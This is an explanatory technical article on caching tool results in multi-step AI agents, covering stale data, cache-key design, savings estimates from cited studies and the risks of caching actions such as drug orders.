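# Caching tool results in multi-step AI agents: savings, outdated findings and audit

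## Tool calls, and where an agent keeps their results

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools, read their results and decide on the next step. A tool is any outside function that the developer lets the model use, such as a database query or a program that measures a tumour on a scan. Multi-step agents often repeat calls, and tools can be slow or charge by the call. Developers therefore cache the results, meaning that they save and reuse them. Web browsers and databases have relied on caching for decades. It poses an extra difficulty for agents because they base their next steps on saved results, and the facts may have changed since the tool ran.

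### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to check whether a patient's drug dose suits her kidney function. The language model can only write text, so to look up a lab result it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the call might name the tool `get_latest_lab` and give a patient number and the word "creatinine" as arguments. Creatinine is a waste product in the blood that doctors measure to judge how well the kidneys work. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the prompt, which is all the text the model gets as input. The software then sends the longer prompt back to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer.

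Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, calls this arrangement a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs and outputs, the model chooses when to call them, and the developer's program or Anthropic's servers run them. The cycle repeats as long as the model's replies end in a tool request.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, using the example of a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls a tool named `shell`, specifying the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. Codex runs the command and appends both the call and its output to the prompt, linked by a shared identification number. The model reads the file's text there and goes on to the edit. An agent could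 make hundreds of such calls before it returns control to the user.

The model receives a description of a tool and later a result but, as Anthropic points out, never the code behind the tool. If the software skipped the laboratory query and returned the value it had saved yesterday, the same sort of text would appear in the same place in the prompt. Nothing in that text would show that the value was reused unless someone had included a date.

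This problem is worse in medicine. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, defines such an agent partly as one that observes only incomplete evidence, such as images, earlier reports and tool outputs, and never the patient's condition directly. A doctor who sees an odd laboratory value can go and examine the patient, but the agent has only the value and whatever other tools are connected to it.

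### Where a result can persist

A tool result can remain in several places after the step that produced it ends. These places differ in what controls the result's reuse and in whether the model can see how old the result is.

| Store | Who decides on reuse | Can the model see that the result is old? |
|---|---|---|
| Running transcript | The model, by relying on earlier text instead of calling again | It sees the order of events, and the time only if the text includes one |
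| Tool-result cache | The software, before the tool runs | Only if the software passes on the retrieval time |
| Agent memory | Usually the model, by calling a memory tool | Only if the saved note has a date |
| Files of intermediate results | The model or the code it writes, by choosing a file or dataset | Yes, where names or metadata hold a timestamp |

The transcript is the simplest place to keep results. Every call and result stays in the prompt, so an agent that needs the creatinine value at step forty can take it from step three without another call. This store needs no setup, but nobody maintains it. Bolin explains that when a setting such as the working folder changes mid-conversation, Codex, where possible, appends a message with the new setting and leaves the earlier one unchanged. The prompt then contains both the old setting and its replacement, and the model has to work out which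 one applies.

Transcripts also outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. When a transcript passes a certain length, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them. In an early version, the model itself wrote a summary to replace them. Such a summary could reduce "Creatinine 1.4, drawn Tuesday" to "kidney function mildly reduced", and a later step would then have no number to compare and no date for judging whether the result was outdated.

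A tool-result cache intercepts each call to a tool and, if it holds a saved answer that qualifies, returns that answer without running the tool. The model's own text still shows an ordinary request for a fresh call. In the agent-building framework Agno, a developer turns caching on with a single setting, for one tool or a whole set of them. According to Agno's *Tool Result Caching*, the framework then saves results on disk and by default reuses them for 3,600 seconds. Agno recommends the feature for development and testing, where an hour-old answer does little harm. But its own sample program turns the cache on for a finance tool and asks for the *current* price of Apple shares. If the program runs twice within an hour and the model makes the same call both times, the second run gets the saved price from the first.

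Some caches are run by the model provider, and the developer may not have thought about them. Anthropic runs one for the tool Claude uses to read web pages. In *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic warns that the returned content may not match the latest version of the page, and that the cache works automatically and its behaviour may change over time. Each result includes its retrieval time in a field named `retrieved_at`, and newer versions of the tool have a setting, `use_cache`, that lets the developer bypass the cache.

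Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* is a developer's account of a disagreement with Claude over a limit in the chat program Slack. Slack's documentation gave the limit as 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude had apparently opened the right page, but it answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, and gave the same answer after the developer switched models and had it investigate again. The developer concluded that the web fetch cache was the most likely cause. That explanation is inferred from a single case, but it is plausible and would account for the repeated answer, because checking a page again doesn't help if the tool returns the same saved copy.

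Agent memory is any store outside the current prompt from which the agent later retrieves earlier results or notes. It can outlast a session, so an agent can use on Thursday something it stored on Monday. Anthropic lists memory among the tools that the model calls and the developer's application executes, alongside tools for editing files and running commands, so writing to memory and reading from it are both tool calls. Memory often holds the model's own wording of a finding, which is one step further from the source than a cached result.

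### Stored results in a medical imaging system

Files of intermediate results are a more structured form of agent memory. In *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present TissueLab, a system that uses such files to answer questions about tissue slides and scans. Its language model plans the work and writes code, while specialised models process the raw images. Each specialised model writes its output to a local file in HDF5, a format for large blocks of numerical data, and the next step reads its inputs from there. TissueLab uses files mainly because a slide image can run to billions of pixels, and the data derived from it would be too large for any prompt.

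One TissueLab task was to measure how deeply a bowel tumour had grown into the surrounding tissue, which helps determine the cancer's stage. TissueLab first segments the slide, marking which regions are tumour, and extracts the outlines. Code written by the language model then measures the distance from each point on the tumour's outline to the nearest point on the tissue's surface layer, and reports the largest distance as the depth. Across 105 tumour samples from 49 patients, the results correlated with pathologists' measurements at 0.843 (1 would be a perfect linear relation), with an average error of about 2 millimetres. Those figures describe the whole system, and storing results may have contributed little to them. The depth is a derived finding, meaning one computed from earlier results, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the stored outline.

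The model finds its inputs by inspecting the file's contents. Datasets have descriptive names, such as `3Dmask` followed by a timestamp, and metadata that include the spacing between image points and the time. The model infers what a dataset is for from its name and the shape of the data, then writes code that loads it. The model therefore chooses what to reuse, and here it has a date to help it choose. But the timestamp on an outline records only when a program produced it, so the model could not tell from it whether the patient has had another scan since.

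Clinicians can see the stored results and change them. If a pathologist finds that the software has labelled healthy cells as tumour, she can correct the annotations, and Li and colleagues report that later runs use the corrected version. Few agent designs give a human such a direct way to repair a stored finding. However, later runs also use any mistaken edit, and a depth computed before an edit is still based on the old outline until someone runs that step again. Li and colleagues also argue that explicit stored results make each decision traceable. The stored results do help with this, but an auditor would also need the version from before the edit.

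Within one workflow, TissueLab keeps information from tumour slides, which do not change, but looks up diagnostic criteria afresh. The agent searches online for the current guideline because criteria such as the 2-millimetre threshold, above which a cancer deposit in a lymph node counts as a macrometastasis, may be revised.

### Why a prompt cache is something else

Developers also use the word "cache" for prompt caching, which does not affect whether a tool runs. Each turn of the agent's loop sends the whole prompt again, and most of it is the same as last time. A provider's prompt cache stores the model's computation for the beginning of the prompt so that the model can resume from there. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the beginning must match exactly, and the saved computation lasts five minutes by default, renewed at each use. The cached text can include tool results from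 earlier steps. Anthropic states that the answer is identical to the one the developer would have received without the cache.

If the transcript contains a creatinine value from Monday, the prompt cache only makes that value cheaper to process. It doesn't check the value or make it any older. When the cache finds no match, the developer pays more and waits longer, but the content of the prompt stays the same.

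Any change to earlier text breaks the match in the prompt cache, so developers who want to save money have a reason to leave old tool results where they are, as Codex does with its settings. A timestamp near the top of the prompt is expensive for the same reason, and Anthropic advises developers to put timestamps after the part they want to reuse. They still need to include one, since a model without the current time cannot tell how old a dated result is.

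### A single lookup

The core of a tool-result cache fits in a few lines of code. In the version below, `time_to_live` is the period the developer sets for each tool.

```
call_with_cache(tool, arguments):
    key   = tool name + arguments
    entry = cache[key]
    if entry exists
       and entry is not marked invalid
       and now - entry.saved_at < time_to_live(tool):
           return entry.result             # hit
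    result = run tool with arguments       # miss
    cache[key] = (result, saved_at = now)
    return result
```

The cache uses a key to decide whether a new call matches a stored one. Here the key consists of the tool's name and its arguments, so a request for patient 17's creatinine matches only an earlier request for the same patient's creatinine. A semantic cache also accepts similar requests, which carries its own risks. A hit is a call that the cache answers, and a miss is one for which the tool must run. The time to live (TTL) is how long the cache may serve a stored result without querying the source again.

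In this example, the time to live is one hour. At 9:00 the agent asks for the creatinine value. The cache holds nothing, so this is a miss, and the software runs the query and saves the answer. At 9:20 the laboratory files a new value. At 9:30 the agent asks again and gets a hit because the entry is only half an hour old. The cache returns the 9:00 answer, which is now stale, meaning it differs from what the source would return. At 10:05 the agent asks a third time. The entry has expired, meaning its time to live has run out, so the tool runs again and returns the new value.

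An entry can expire without being stale. If the laboratory had filed nothing at 9:20, the entry would still have expired at 10:00, with a correct value in it. The lookup can detect expiry because it compares two clock times, but detecting staleness would mean consulting the source, which the cache is meant to avoid. Invalidation deals with staleness by having something outside the lookup mark the entry as unusable when the data behind it change. If the laboratory system had sent such a signal at 9:20, the 9:30 call would have been a miss. Somebody has to build that signal, and many sources do not offer one.

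`saved_at` records when the software fetched the value, which may be two days after the blood sample was taken. A cache entry one minute old can therefore hold a value from a two-day-old sample.

Real caches also need a way to decide what to store. In *ToolCaching*, Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) separate requests for information from commands that change something, and note that one tool can do both. For example, a messaging tool may read the latest message or send a new one. Their system never caches commands. If it did, an agent that tried to send the same reminder twice could get the stored confirmation of the first message without the second being sent. For requests that qualify, they suggest times to live from 60 seconds for real-time data to an hour for static knowledge, because they consider any single period for all tools either unsafe or wasteful.

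*TVCACHE* (2026) sets a much stricter condition for agents in training, where many copies of a model attempt the same task in parallel, each in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and repeat one another's tool calls. A tool's output depends on its arguments and on every change that earlier calls made in the sandbox, so a correct cache may reuse a result only when the sandbox's state exactly matches the state in which the tool first ran. Software can enforce this because it executed all the tool calls that make up the sandbox's history.

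A hospital has no such complete history, because patients deteriorate and laboratories correct their reports without any tool call from the agent. Only the cache's key and a clock are available for determining when an earlier result can stand in for a new check.

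## How much repeated work caching saves

A tool-result cache saves work only when a call repeats an earlier one, so its value depends on how often agents repeat calls. Studies have found repetition rates from zero to more than half, depending on the task and on whether they counted repeats within one run or across many users.

### How often agents repeat calls

*MEMTRACK* (2025) tested agents that work across several platforms, including Slack and the ticket tracker Linear, and found that about 20% of their tool calls were redundant. One agent built on GPT-5 listed its unread Slack messages in its 11th call and again in its 23rd. In another run, it opened the same ticket in its 8th and 25th calls. A language model judged which calls were redundant. The Slack case is debatable because new messages can arrive between two calls, and a cache would have answered the second call with the old list.

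*CARE-PO* (2026) is stricter, counting a call as a repeat only if its tool name and normalised arguments exactly match those of an earlier call. The most harmful pattern it describes is a loop in which an agent's last three or more calls are all near-duplicates. Such a loop often continues until the agent runs out of calls and cannot answer. A cache would make each round cheaper, but it wouldn't end the loop, and the developer would still pay to run the model in every round.

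Many repeats occur across tasks and users. Zhai and colleagues found that over 40% of tool calls in a film-recommendation dataset were repeats. Each of the dataset's 500 questions asks which of four films is most like a set of four others, so popular films probably recur. Coding tasks can also share files. In *Cortex*, Ruan, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that nearly every task in a set from one software project needed the same file, while only 28% needed the next most commonly used one.

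*KGCache* (2026) tested caching on two collections of questions about a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. No question appeared twice, so a cache that required an exact match had no hits. Results from test collections are therefore weak evidence of savings in real use, where popular requests recur.

### A day of production traffic

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real use, based on 24 hours of logs from deployed agents. One agent, which searches the web before it answers a question, made 373,678 searches in 141,376 sessions. About 27% of the distinct queries came up more than once, and these accounted for 67.3% of all searches. An office assistant made 4,389 web fetches in 2,386 sessions, and the 24% of addresses it fetched more than once accounted for 64% of the fetches.

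Chang and colleagues then tested a cache on these logs. It reused a search result only for an identical query and a page only for the same address, and each entry expired after ten minutes. The cache removed 35.2% of redundant searches and saved 27 hours of search time, or 19.3% of the total.

Those two percentages are shares of different totals. The first search for any query has to run, so only later ones are redundant. Queries that came up once made up 73% of distinct queries and 32.7% of searches, which implies about 167,000 distinct queries and leaves about 206,000 redundant searches. Removing 35.2% of those avoids about 73,000 searches, or 19% of all searches, which fits the 19.3% saving in time. The cache's hit rate was therefore about 19%, and anyone who reads 35.2% as the hit rate will expect nearly twice the real saving. The avoided searches would have cost about $360 that day at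 the Google price Ruan and colleagues quote, $5 per 1,000 searches.

Most of the redundant searches still ran, presumably because they came more than ten minutes after the cache stored the result. A longer time to live would prevent more of them, but the cached results would be older.

For web fetches, the cache removed 11.65% of redundant calls and saved 32 minutes, or 16.5% of total fetch time. The same arithmetic gives only about 270 avoided fetches, 6% of the total. Each would have taken about 7 seconds on average, although 90% of all fetches took less than 5 seconds. Either the repeated fetches were for unusually slow pages, or the 11.65% is a share of something other than redundant fetches. I would put less weight on this result than on the one for searches.

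The effect on a whole session is even smaller. Search took 35% of the question-answering agent's median session time, so a 19.3% cut in search time would shorten that session by about 7%. Fetching took only 2.9% of the office assistant's median session time, so the saving there would be about half a percent. Chang and colleagues measured calls and time, but did not check whether the reused results still matched what a new call would have returned.

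### What ToolCaching keeps and what it discards

A cache with limited space also needs a rule for which results to store and which to drop. The usual rule, least recently used (LRU), stores every result and, when space runs out, drops the one that has gone unused the longest. This treats a free 50-millisecond lookup the same as a paid two-second search. ToolCaching, a system by Zhai and colleagues, takes the difference into account.

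It first excludes commands and any result with a time to live of 60 seconds or less. Because 60 seconds is also its default for real-time data, such data never enter the cache unless a developer sets a longer period. Each remaining result gets a value, for which the experiments used these weights:

```
value = 0.8 × latency
      + 0.2 × (cost / size)
      - 0.2 × e^(-TTL / τ)
```

Latency is how long the call took, cost is its price or its use of computing power, and size is how much space the result takes up. The software rescales each to run from 0 to 1. The last term is a penalty for results that go out of date quickly, and τ is the average lifetime of a cache entry. The penalty is about 0.07 for a result whose time to live equals τ and 0.01 for one that lasts three times as long.

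To decide what to admit to the cache, ToolCaching groups requests by tool. If a group is busy but has a low hit ratio, it splits the group by the first argument and then, if necessary, by user. For example, it might separate weather requests for New York from those for other cities, then split the New York requests by user. An algorithm uses the groups' hit ratios and average values to choose which ones to admit. It usually picks groups that have done well but sometimes tries one with little history, in case it does better.

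To make room in the cache, the software first evicts (removes) expired entries. If the cache is still full, it considers the 10% of entries that have gone unused longest and evicts the one with the lowest score, which combines the entry's value and hit ratio. A slow, expensive lookup can therefore stay in the cache longer than a cheap one that an agent used more recently.

Zhai and colleagues report that ToolCaching achieves up to 11% higher hit ratios and up to 34% lower latency, but these figures come from different experiments with different baselines. The 11% gain is over LRU and CACA, an earlier admission method that ignores cost, on synthetic workloads of 1,000 requests to six tools. On the workload dominated by a few requests, ToolCaching also cut total latency by up to 17.3% and resource cost by up to 6.4% compared with those two policies.

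The 34% comes from the film questions, where average time fell from 16.2 seconds without a cache to 10.7 seconds with one. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as a gain over standard policies. In that run the cache had room for every call, so it never had to evict anything for space, and a plain cache of the same size might have done as well. When the cache had room for only a fifth of the calls, average time fell to 13.8 seconds, a saving of 15%. On a second dataset, of 113 questions that combine factual lookups with arithmetic, the largest cache saved 23%.

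In a simulation with ten users, grouping by user raised the hit ratio from 15.5% to 18.8% in the smallest cache but by less than one percentage point in the largest. ToolCaching as a whole added about 15% to processor use and 10% to memory use.

ToolCaching uses a language model to label each request as a command or a query and to suggest a time to live. Zhai and colleagues checked the model's output on 50 requests. It got the type right in 49 and the time to live right in 46. They did not test whether reused results were still correct or whether caching changed the agent's final answers.

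### From a hit rate to a shorter run

A simple formula connects the hit rate to the time an agent spends on tools. Every call pays for the lookup, and only the misses pay for the tool as well:

```
expected tool time = lookup time + (1 - hit rate) × tool time
```

Suppose a tool takes 1 second, a cache lookup takes 5 milliseconds and 35% of calls hit the cache. The expected time per call is 0.005 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.655 seconds, which is 34.5% less than without caching.

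The cache does not speed up the agent's text generation, so the saving on a whole run depends on how much of it tools take up. *TVCACHE* reports averages for three training workloads, ranging from 7% to 43% of the run. At 43%, the whole run gets about 15% shorter (0.43 × 34.5%), and at 7% it gets about 2% shorter. Search agents can be near the upper end. In one that Ruan and colleagues timed, retrieving outside data took 40–50% of the run.

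The table applies the formula to the same 1-second tool at three hit rates. The lowest is close to the real rate for searches in the production logs. Ruan and colleagues report rates higher than all three for workloads dominated by a few topics.

| Hit rate | Expected time per call | Run shortened by, if tools take 43% | Run shortened by, if tools take 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.815 seconds | 8% | 1% |
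| 35% | 0.655 seconds | 15% | 2% |
| 85% | 0.155 seconds | 36% | 6% |

By the same formula, tool calls can become at most 1 / (1 − hit rate) times as fast on average, even if lookups take no time. When *KGCache* accepted similar questions as well as identical ones, a hit was up to 18 times as fast as a miss, but at most 8.2% of questions were hits. The maximum speedup at that rate is 1.09, and the best overall speedup was 1.08. *TVCACHE* derives a 2.9-fold speedup for database queries from a 33% hit rate, which is an error because the maximum at that rate is about 1.5.

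A cache saves time only if the hit rate is greater than the lookup time divided by the tool time. For the 1-second tool that threshold is half a percent, but for a fast tool with a slow lookup it can be too high to reach. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that skips calls close in meaning to earlier ones. Compared with a version that looked only for exact repeats, the method cut the average number of tool calls from 1.56 to 1.40 and the amount of text processed by 11%, with no loss in answer quality. But the runs took 18% longer, because comparing meanings took more time than the skipped local lookups would have. The same method could easily save time or money with a slow or paid remote tool.

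The formula assumes that calls run one after another and that hits are spread evenly over fast and slow calls. The first assumption fails for the film questions, because the agent can look up eight films at once and then has to wait for the slowest. If hits are independent and the hit rate is 51%, all eight lookups would be hits less than 1% of the time. The formula also measures only time, so it doesn't distinguish hits that return stale values from hits that return current ones.

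### Whether the answers stayed correct

Some studies compared answers with and without a cache. *SODIUM* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest gain. Its agent fills in tables with figures from the web, such as household statistics from Italy's statistics office for each year from 1998 to 2016. For every cell it completes, the agent saves the source page and the path of links that led there. For the next cell, it first tries the page it used for the cell to the left or above, and if that fails, it looks for similar paths.

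Hu and colleagues ran the agent with and without this cache on 105 tables containing 2,149 cells. The average cost per cell fell from $1.36 to $0.41, and accuracy rose from 84.4% to 91.1%. The share of tables with every cell correct rose from 31% to 52%. The researchers used a language model to check whether answers matched in meaning, but accuracy also rose under exact matching, from 60.0% to 69.5%.

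A cache can improve accuracy because a page with the right figure for 1998 is a good guide to where the figure for 1999 is, and staying with one source helps keep the units the same. The agent still reads a new value for each cell, so it mainly reuses the knowledge of where to look. This is much safer than reusing an old laboratory value for a patient whose condition may have changed.

Other comparisons found no harm. Ruan and colleagues tested a system that reuses results for similar queries after a small language model has checked the match, and they report accuracy virtually identical to that of an agent without a cache. *KGCache* found no measurable loss in answer quality, and *TVCACHE* found that models in training earned similar rewards with and without its cache. These comparisons help show whether a cache returns the right stored result, but a test on fixed data cannot show what happens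 when the source changes after the result is saved.

### Resuming a job and keeping one value

Saved results also help when a long job is interrupted. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a children's hospital's records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease and could benefit from genetic sequencing. One of its agents reads up to ten clinical notes per candidate and judges whether testing is medically necessary. The software saves the results after each patient, so a job can resume without repeating completed calls.

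In the evaluation, this agent had 2,729 candidates to review. If the job had crashed after the 2,000th, only the remaining 729 would have needed new calls. Liu and colleagues do not report how often jobs failed or how much money caching saved, and they tested accuracy only for the screening system as a whole. Reusing cached results is fairly safe here because the agent reads only notes from before a fixed screening date. Without such a date, a job that stopped on Monday and resumed on Thursday would judge some patients on older records than others.

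Caching also lets every step of an analysis use the same value. *AutoMARS* (Quan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks US counties by their supply chain risks, using data on matters such as natural disasters and traffic accidents. Its system saves each tool's output on disk under a key built from the locations in the request, so a repeated request returns the same figures. The paper presents this as a way to make reuse efficient and consistent. If the figures could change between comparisons, a county might move up the ranking only because the agent looked it up later.

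The same property is a fault when the stored value is wrong. One AutoMARS tool counts federal disaster declarations from 2020 to the present. In a worked example, it returned four for Cobb County, Georgia. If the government declared another disaster there the next day, a repeated request would still return four, because the lookup that Quan and colleagues describe checks only whether the key matches. The new comparison would match the earlier one, but both would be out of date.

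Suppose a hospital agent calculates doses of three drugs from a creatinine value of 1.4, and the laboratory corrects the value to 2.1 after the second calculation. Without a cache, the agent would query the laboratory for each dose and base the third on 2.1. A pharmacist might notice that the plan used two different values and ask which was right. With a cache, the agent would base all three doses on 1.4, and the pharmacist would see no discrepancy.

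## Deciding whether two tool calls are the same

A cache can safely reuse a result only if the tool would give the same answer now. Comparing the text of two calls is easy but not enough to establish this, because much of what determines the answer isn't in the call.

### Building an exact key

An agent can write the same request in several ways, for example by giving the patient number before or after the test name. An exact-match cache therefore puts each call into a standard form. It then hashes that form, which converts the text into a short fingerprint of fixed length.

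```
call 1:         get_latest_lab(patient=17, test="creatinine")
call 2:         get_latest_lab(test="creatinine", patient=17)
standard form:  ["get_latest_lab", {"patient": 17, "test": "creatinine"}]
key:            hash(standard form)
```

When two tool calls produce the same key, the second gets the first one's result. Zhai and colleagues use such keys, and their method also handles arguments nested inside other arguments.

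The standard form has to keep the fields separate. If the software joined the values without a separator, "ward 1, bed 12" and "ward 11, bed 2" would both become "112", and one patient's result could be returned for the other. Model Context Protocol's *caching* warns developers about such collisions. This document covers the official Python library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

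Exact matching misses requests that mean the same thing in different words. In *TVCACHE*, tools that took free text had the lowest hit rates, while a captioning tool that took segment numbers did better. Such a miss only slows the agent down. Matching by similarity recovers some of these hits but also returns some wrong results. Leaving an argument out of the cache key is riskier than exact matching. TanStack, a set of libraries for web developers, allows this, and its example ignores the page number. With a tool that returns laboratory results one page at a time, a request for page 2 would then get the cached page 1.

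### What the arguments leave out

A tool's answer can also depend on things the model never writes into the call. Omitting any of the following from the cache key can cause a wrong hit.

| Missing from the key | Example of a wrong hit |
|---|---|
| Tool version | The hospital changes the formula in its kidney-function calculator, and the cache returns a figure from the old formula |
| Model version | A developer retrains the model that outlines tumours, and the agent gets an outline from the old model |
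| Data version | A drug database adds a warning, and the cache still returns "no known interactions" |
| Patient | The software takes the patient from the open chart, so the key contains only "creatinine", and the next patient gets the last one's value |
| User's access rights | A psychiatrist opens restricted notes, and a receptionist's identical request gets them from the cache |
| Defaults | The agent asks for "today's" appointments at 23:50 and again at 00:10, and gets yesterday's list |

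A problem similar to the missing patient occurs in agent training. *TVCACHE* describes agents that answer questions about videos by requesting captions for numbered segments. Each agent's video is already loaded in its sandbox, so the calls don't name it, and agents watching different videos make identical calls. A cache keyed on the call alone would return a caption from the wrong video.

In *TwinHash*, Yun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error by removing safeguards from their cache one at a time. When they let coding agents share the results of file-reading commands across software projects, all 126 cache hits were wrong.

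*Result Caching* describes how ToolUniverse, a library of biomedical tools, handles tool versions. The library puts a fingerprint of each tool's source code and parameter list into the cache key, so the cache ignores old entries when either changes. But if a tool only forwards requests to a model on another company's server, that company can replace the model without changing the local code. The key then also needs the model's version, if the provider reports one.

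The software can replace "today" with the actual date before it computes the key. It can't do the same for "latest", because identifying the latest result requires the query that the cache is meant to avoid. The tool `get_latest_lab` has this problem however the developer builds the key.

To enforce access rights, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) library stores private results in a separate partition for each user. The protocol's guidance is to derive the partition from a verified credential, never from data in the request, which an agent's model writes and may attribute to the wrong user. Editions of the documentation for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP tools, differ on what the cache key contains. One describes a key made only from the method name and arguments, while another adds the tool's version and the caller's access token, so developers need to check what their installed release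 does.

Each field added to the cache key reduces reuse. If the key includes the user, the agent calls the tool twice when two doctors look up the same public guideline.

### When the same call should get a new answer

Agents often change the thing they are reading, so identical calls can have different correct results. *TVCACHE* gives the example of a debugging agent that prints a file with `cat foo.py`, patches it, and prints it again with the same command. A cache keyed on the tool's name and arguments would return the unpatched text the second time, and the agent might conclude that its patch had failed.

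In one test by Yun and colleagues, 22 of 103 reads that agents repeated after a write returned something different. A cache that discards everything after each write avoids reusing such outdated results, but in this test it would also have discarded the 81 that were safe to reuse.

Some tools, especially those that use a language model, give different answers even when nothing has changed. Yun and colleagues therefore run each tool without reuse at first and compare its outputs. If a tool ever returns two different outputs for the same key, the cache excludes that tool. Database lookups passed this test. For less predictable tools, such as code generation by a language model, reusing a stored result would have been wrong for 18% to 100% of repeated calls.

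### Matching the whole history of calls

*TVCACHE* handles changes of state by comparing everything the agent has done so far. Copies of a model that train on the same task start from identical sandboxes, and the software records their calls in one graph. Each node holds a call, its result and sometimes a snapshot of the sandbox just after the call. A path from the root is a sequence of calls that some copy of the model has already made.

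Suppose the first copy reads a file, applies patch A and reads the file again. A second copy then does the following:

1. It reads the file. The graph has a path that starts with this read, so the call is a hit.
2. It applies patch A. "Read, patch A" is also on the path, so the software returns the saved reply without running the patch again.
3. It reads the file again and gets the patched text, because its whole history matches.
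4. It runs the project's tests, which the first copy never did. This is a miss. The software looks for the longest-prefix match, the longest stored sequence that agrees with the agent's history from the beginning. Here that is the first three calls. If the software saved the sandbox at that point, it makes a copy and runs only the tests there.

If a third copy applied patch B instead, its history would differ from the stored path after the first read. Its second `cat foo.py` would therefore miss the cache, even though the command is the same.

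If no sandbox was saved at the end of the matching sequence, the software reruns the whole sequence in a new sandbox. It saves a sandbox only after calls that take longer to run than the sandbox takes to save and restore, so it usually saves one after a long compilation but not after reading a small file.

Comparing complete histories misses reusable results when two copies make the same harmless calls in a different order. Developers can therefore mark calls that leave the sandbox unchanged as stateless, and the software skips these when it compares histories. Only two of the six video tools, the ones that load and preprocess the video, change the sandbox. After those two steps, copies working on the same video can share results whatever order they call the other tools in. The software treats any unmarked call as one that changes the sandbox, which is sensible for terminal commands because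 they can do almost anything.

### Hit rates and speed in training

*TVCACHE* reports results for three training workloads.

| Workload | Average hit rate | Effect of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks, such as compiling code | 14–25%, depending on model and difficulty | Median tool call 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast |
| Database queries | 33% | A hit takes 6.5 milliseconds, against 56.6 for running the query |
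| Questions about three-minute videos | 64% | Use of a paid captioning model falls to a third |

The paper's headline figures are hit rates of up to 70% and median tool time reduced by a factor of up to 6.9. They come from different workloads, and both make the cache look more useful than it was.

Hit rates were highest for the video questions, especially for the two calls that load and preprocess the video. The prompt told every copy to begin with these calls. But they took almost no time even without a cache, because the researchers had done the real preprocessing in advance.

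The 6.9-fold gain is for the smaller of two models on medium-difficulty terminal tasks, where the median call fell from 18.7 seconds to 2.7. The average hit rate there was only 14%. If hits were spread evenly over fast and slow calls, they would lower the median only to what had been the 42nd percentile of call times without the cache. According to an appendix, the speedup came mainly from preparing sandboxes in advance, which removed the wait for them to start and stop. A developer could get much of that benefit without reusing any results.

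Training rewards were similar with and without the cache on all three workloads, which is good evidence that the cache does not often cause harmful errors. But a few wrong results among thousands of calls would hardly affect the rewards, so the case for correctness depends mainly on the logic of the design.

### When the call history determines the state

*TVCACHE* claims that an identical history of calls guarantees an identical sandbox, and therefore an identical result. Its proof that the software can skip stateless calls assumes that a tool's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox, and that developers have marked the stateless calls correctly. The guarantee also requires that every copy of the sandbox starts from the same state and that only the recorded calls change it.

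Sandboxes mostly meet these conditions. But a command that installs the newest version of a package depends on a server outside the sandbox, so the same history can produce a different state next week. A restored terminal sandbox could also lack a background server that an earlier call had started, because the software saves these sandboxes with Docker's commit function, which keeps files but not running programs.

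The guarantee fails for a live hospital record, because other people make most of the changes to it, and those changes don't appear in the agent's call history. Suppose an agent only reads the record, and a developer correctly marks all its calls as stateless. The software then leaves those calls out of the agent's history, so the history is empty on both Monday and Thursday. A request for creatinine on Thursday would match Monday's and return the old value.

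Yun and colleagues tested what happens when a cache tracks only an agent's own changes while others write to the same data. Up to 66% of database hits and 93% of file hits were stale. The tests were deliberately harsh. In one database test, an outside program changed a row after about half of all statements, and in the file test, each outside edit changed a line that the agent would later read. Hospital records usually change more slowly, so error rates would probably be lower, but the errors would still come from changes the cache doesn't track.

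A cache can avoid returning outdated results by keeping a counter for each resource, such as a record, table or file, and including it in the key. The counter goes up whenever anyone changes the resource, so the next read gets a new key and misses the cache. In tests, this eliminated stale hits, and the cache could still serve between 7% and 79% of reads, depending on the type of read.

The method works only if the signal that data has changed arrives before the next read that depends on that data. In a hospital, every system that writes to the record would have to send these signals promptly. Searches across many records also benefit less, because a change to any one record can alter the answer. For one such search, the hit rate was 28%, compared with 55% under a simpler scheme with one counter per session. A search for all patients on a ward who have raised creatinine would have the same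 problem.

A hospital could instead give the agent a frozen copy of its records. Nobody else writes to the copy, so matching by call history would work again. The copy would suit studying last year's patients but not choosing a dose this afternoon.

### Calls that act

Applying a patch is an action, but *TVCACHE* returns its result from the cache because it can also recreate a sandbox with the patch applied. No cache can do this for a drug order, a message or a booking, because the effect has to happen in the outside world.

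Suppose an agent orders a single dose of potassium on Monday. The patient's level is still low on Tuesday, so the agent places an identical order. If the cache returns Monday's confirmation, the agent reports that it has ordered the dose, but the pharmacy never receives the second order. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this outcome a "missing committed effect". In their main example, the software gets no confirmation and wrongly assumes that an action succeeded. A cache hit is harder to notice because the agent gets a normal confirmation and has no error to investigate.

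If a classifier mistakes a read for an action, the only loss is a chance to save time. Mistaking an action for a read is more serious. The first call runs normally and the cache stores its confirmation, but if the agent repeats the action before that confirmation expires, the cache returns the stored confirmation and the action doesn't run again. A test that places each order once would not reveal this error.

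Wrongly marking an action as stateless can also make later reads outdated, because a cache that tracks state does not count that action as a change. An agent that cancels an order and then lists the active orders could get the old list and try to cancel the order again.

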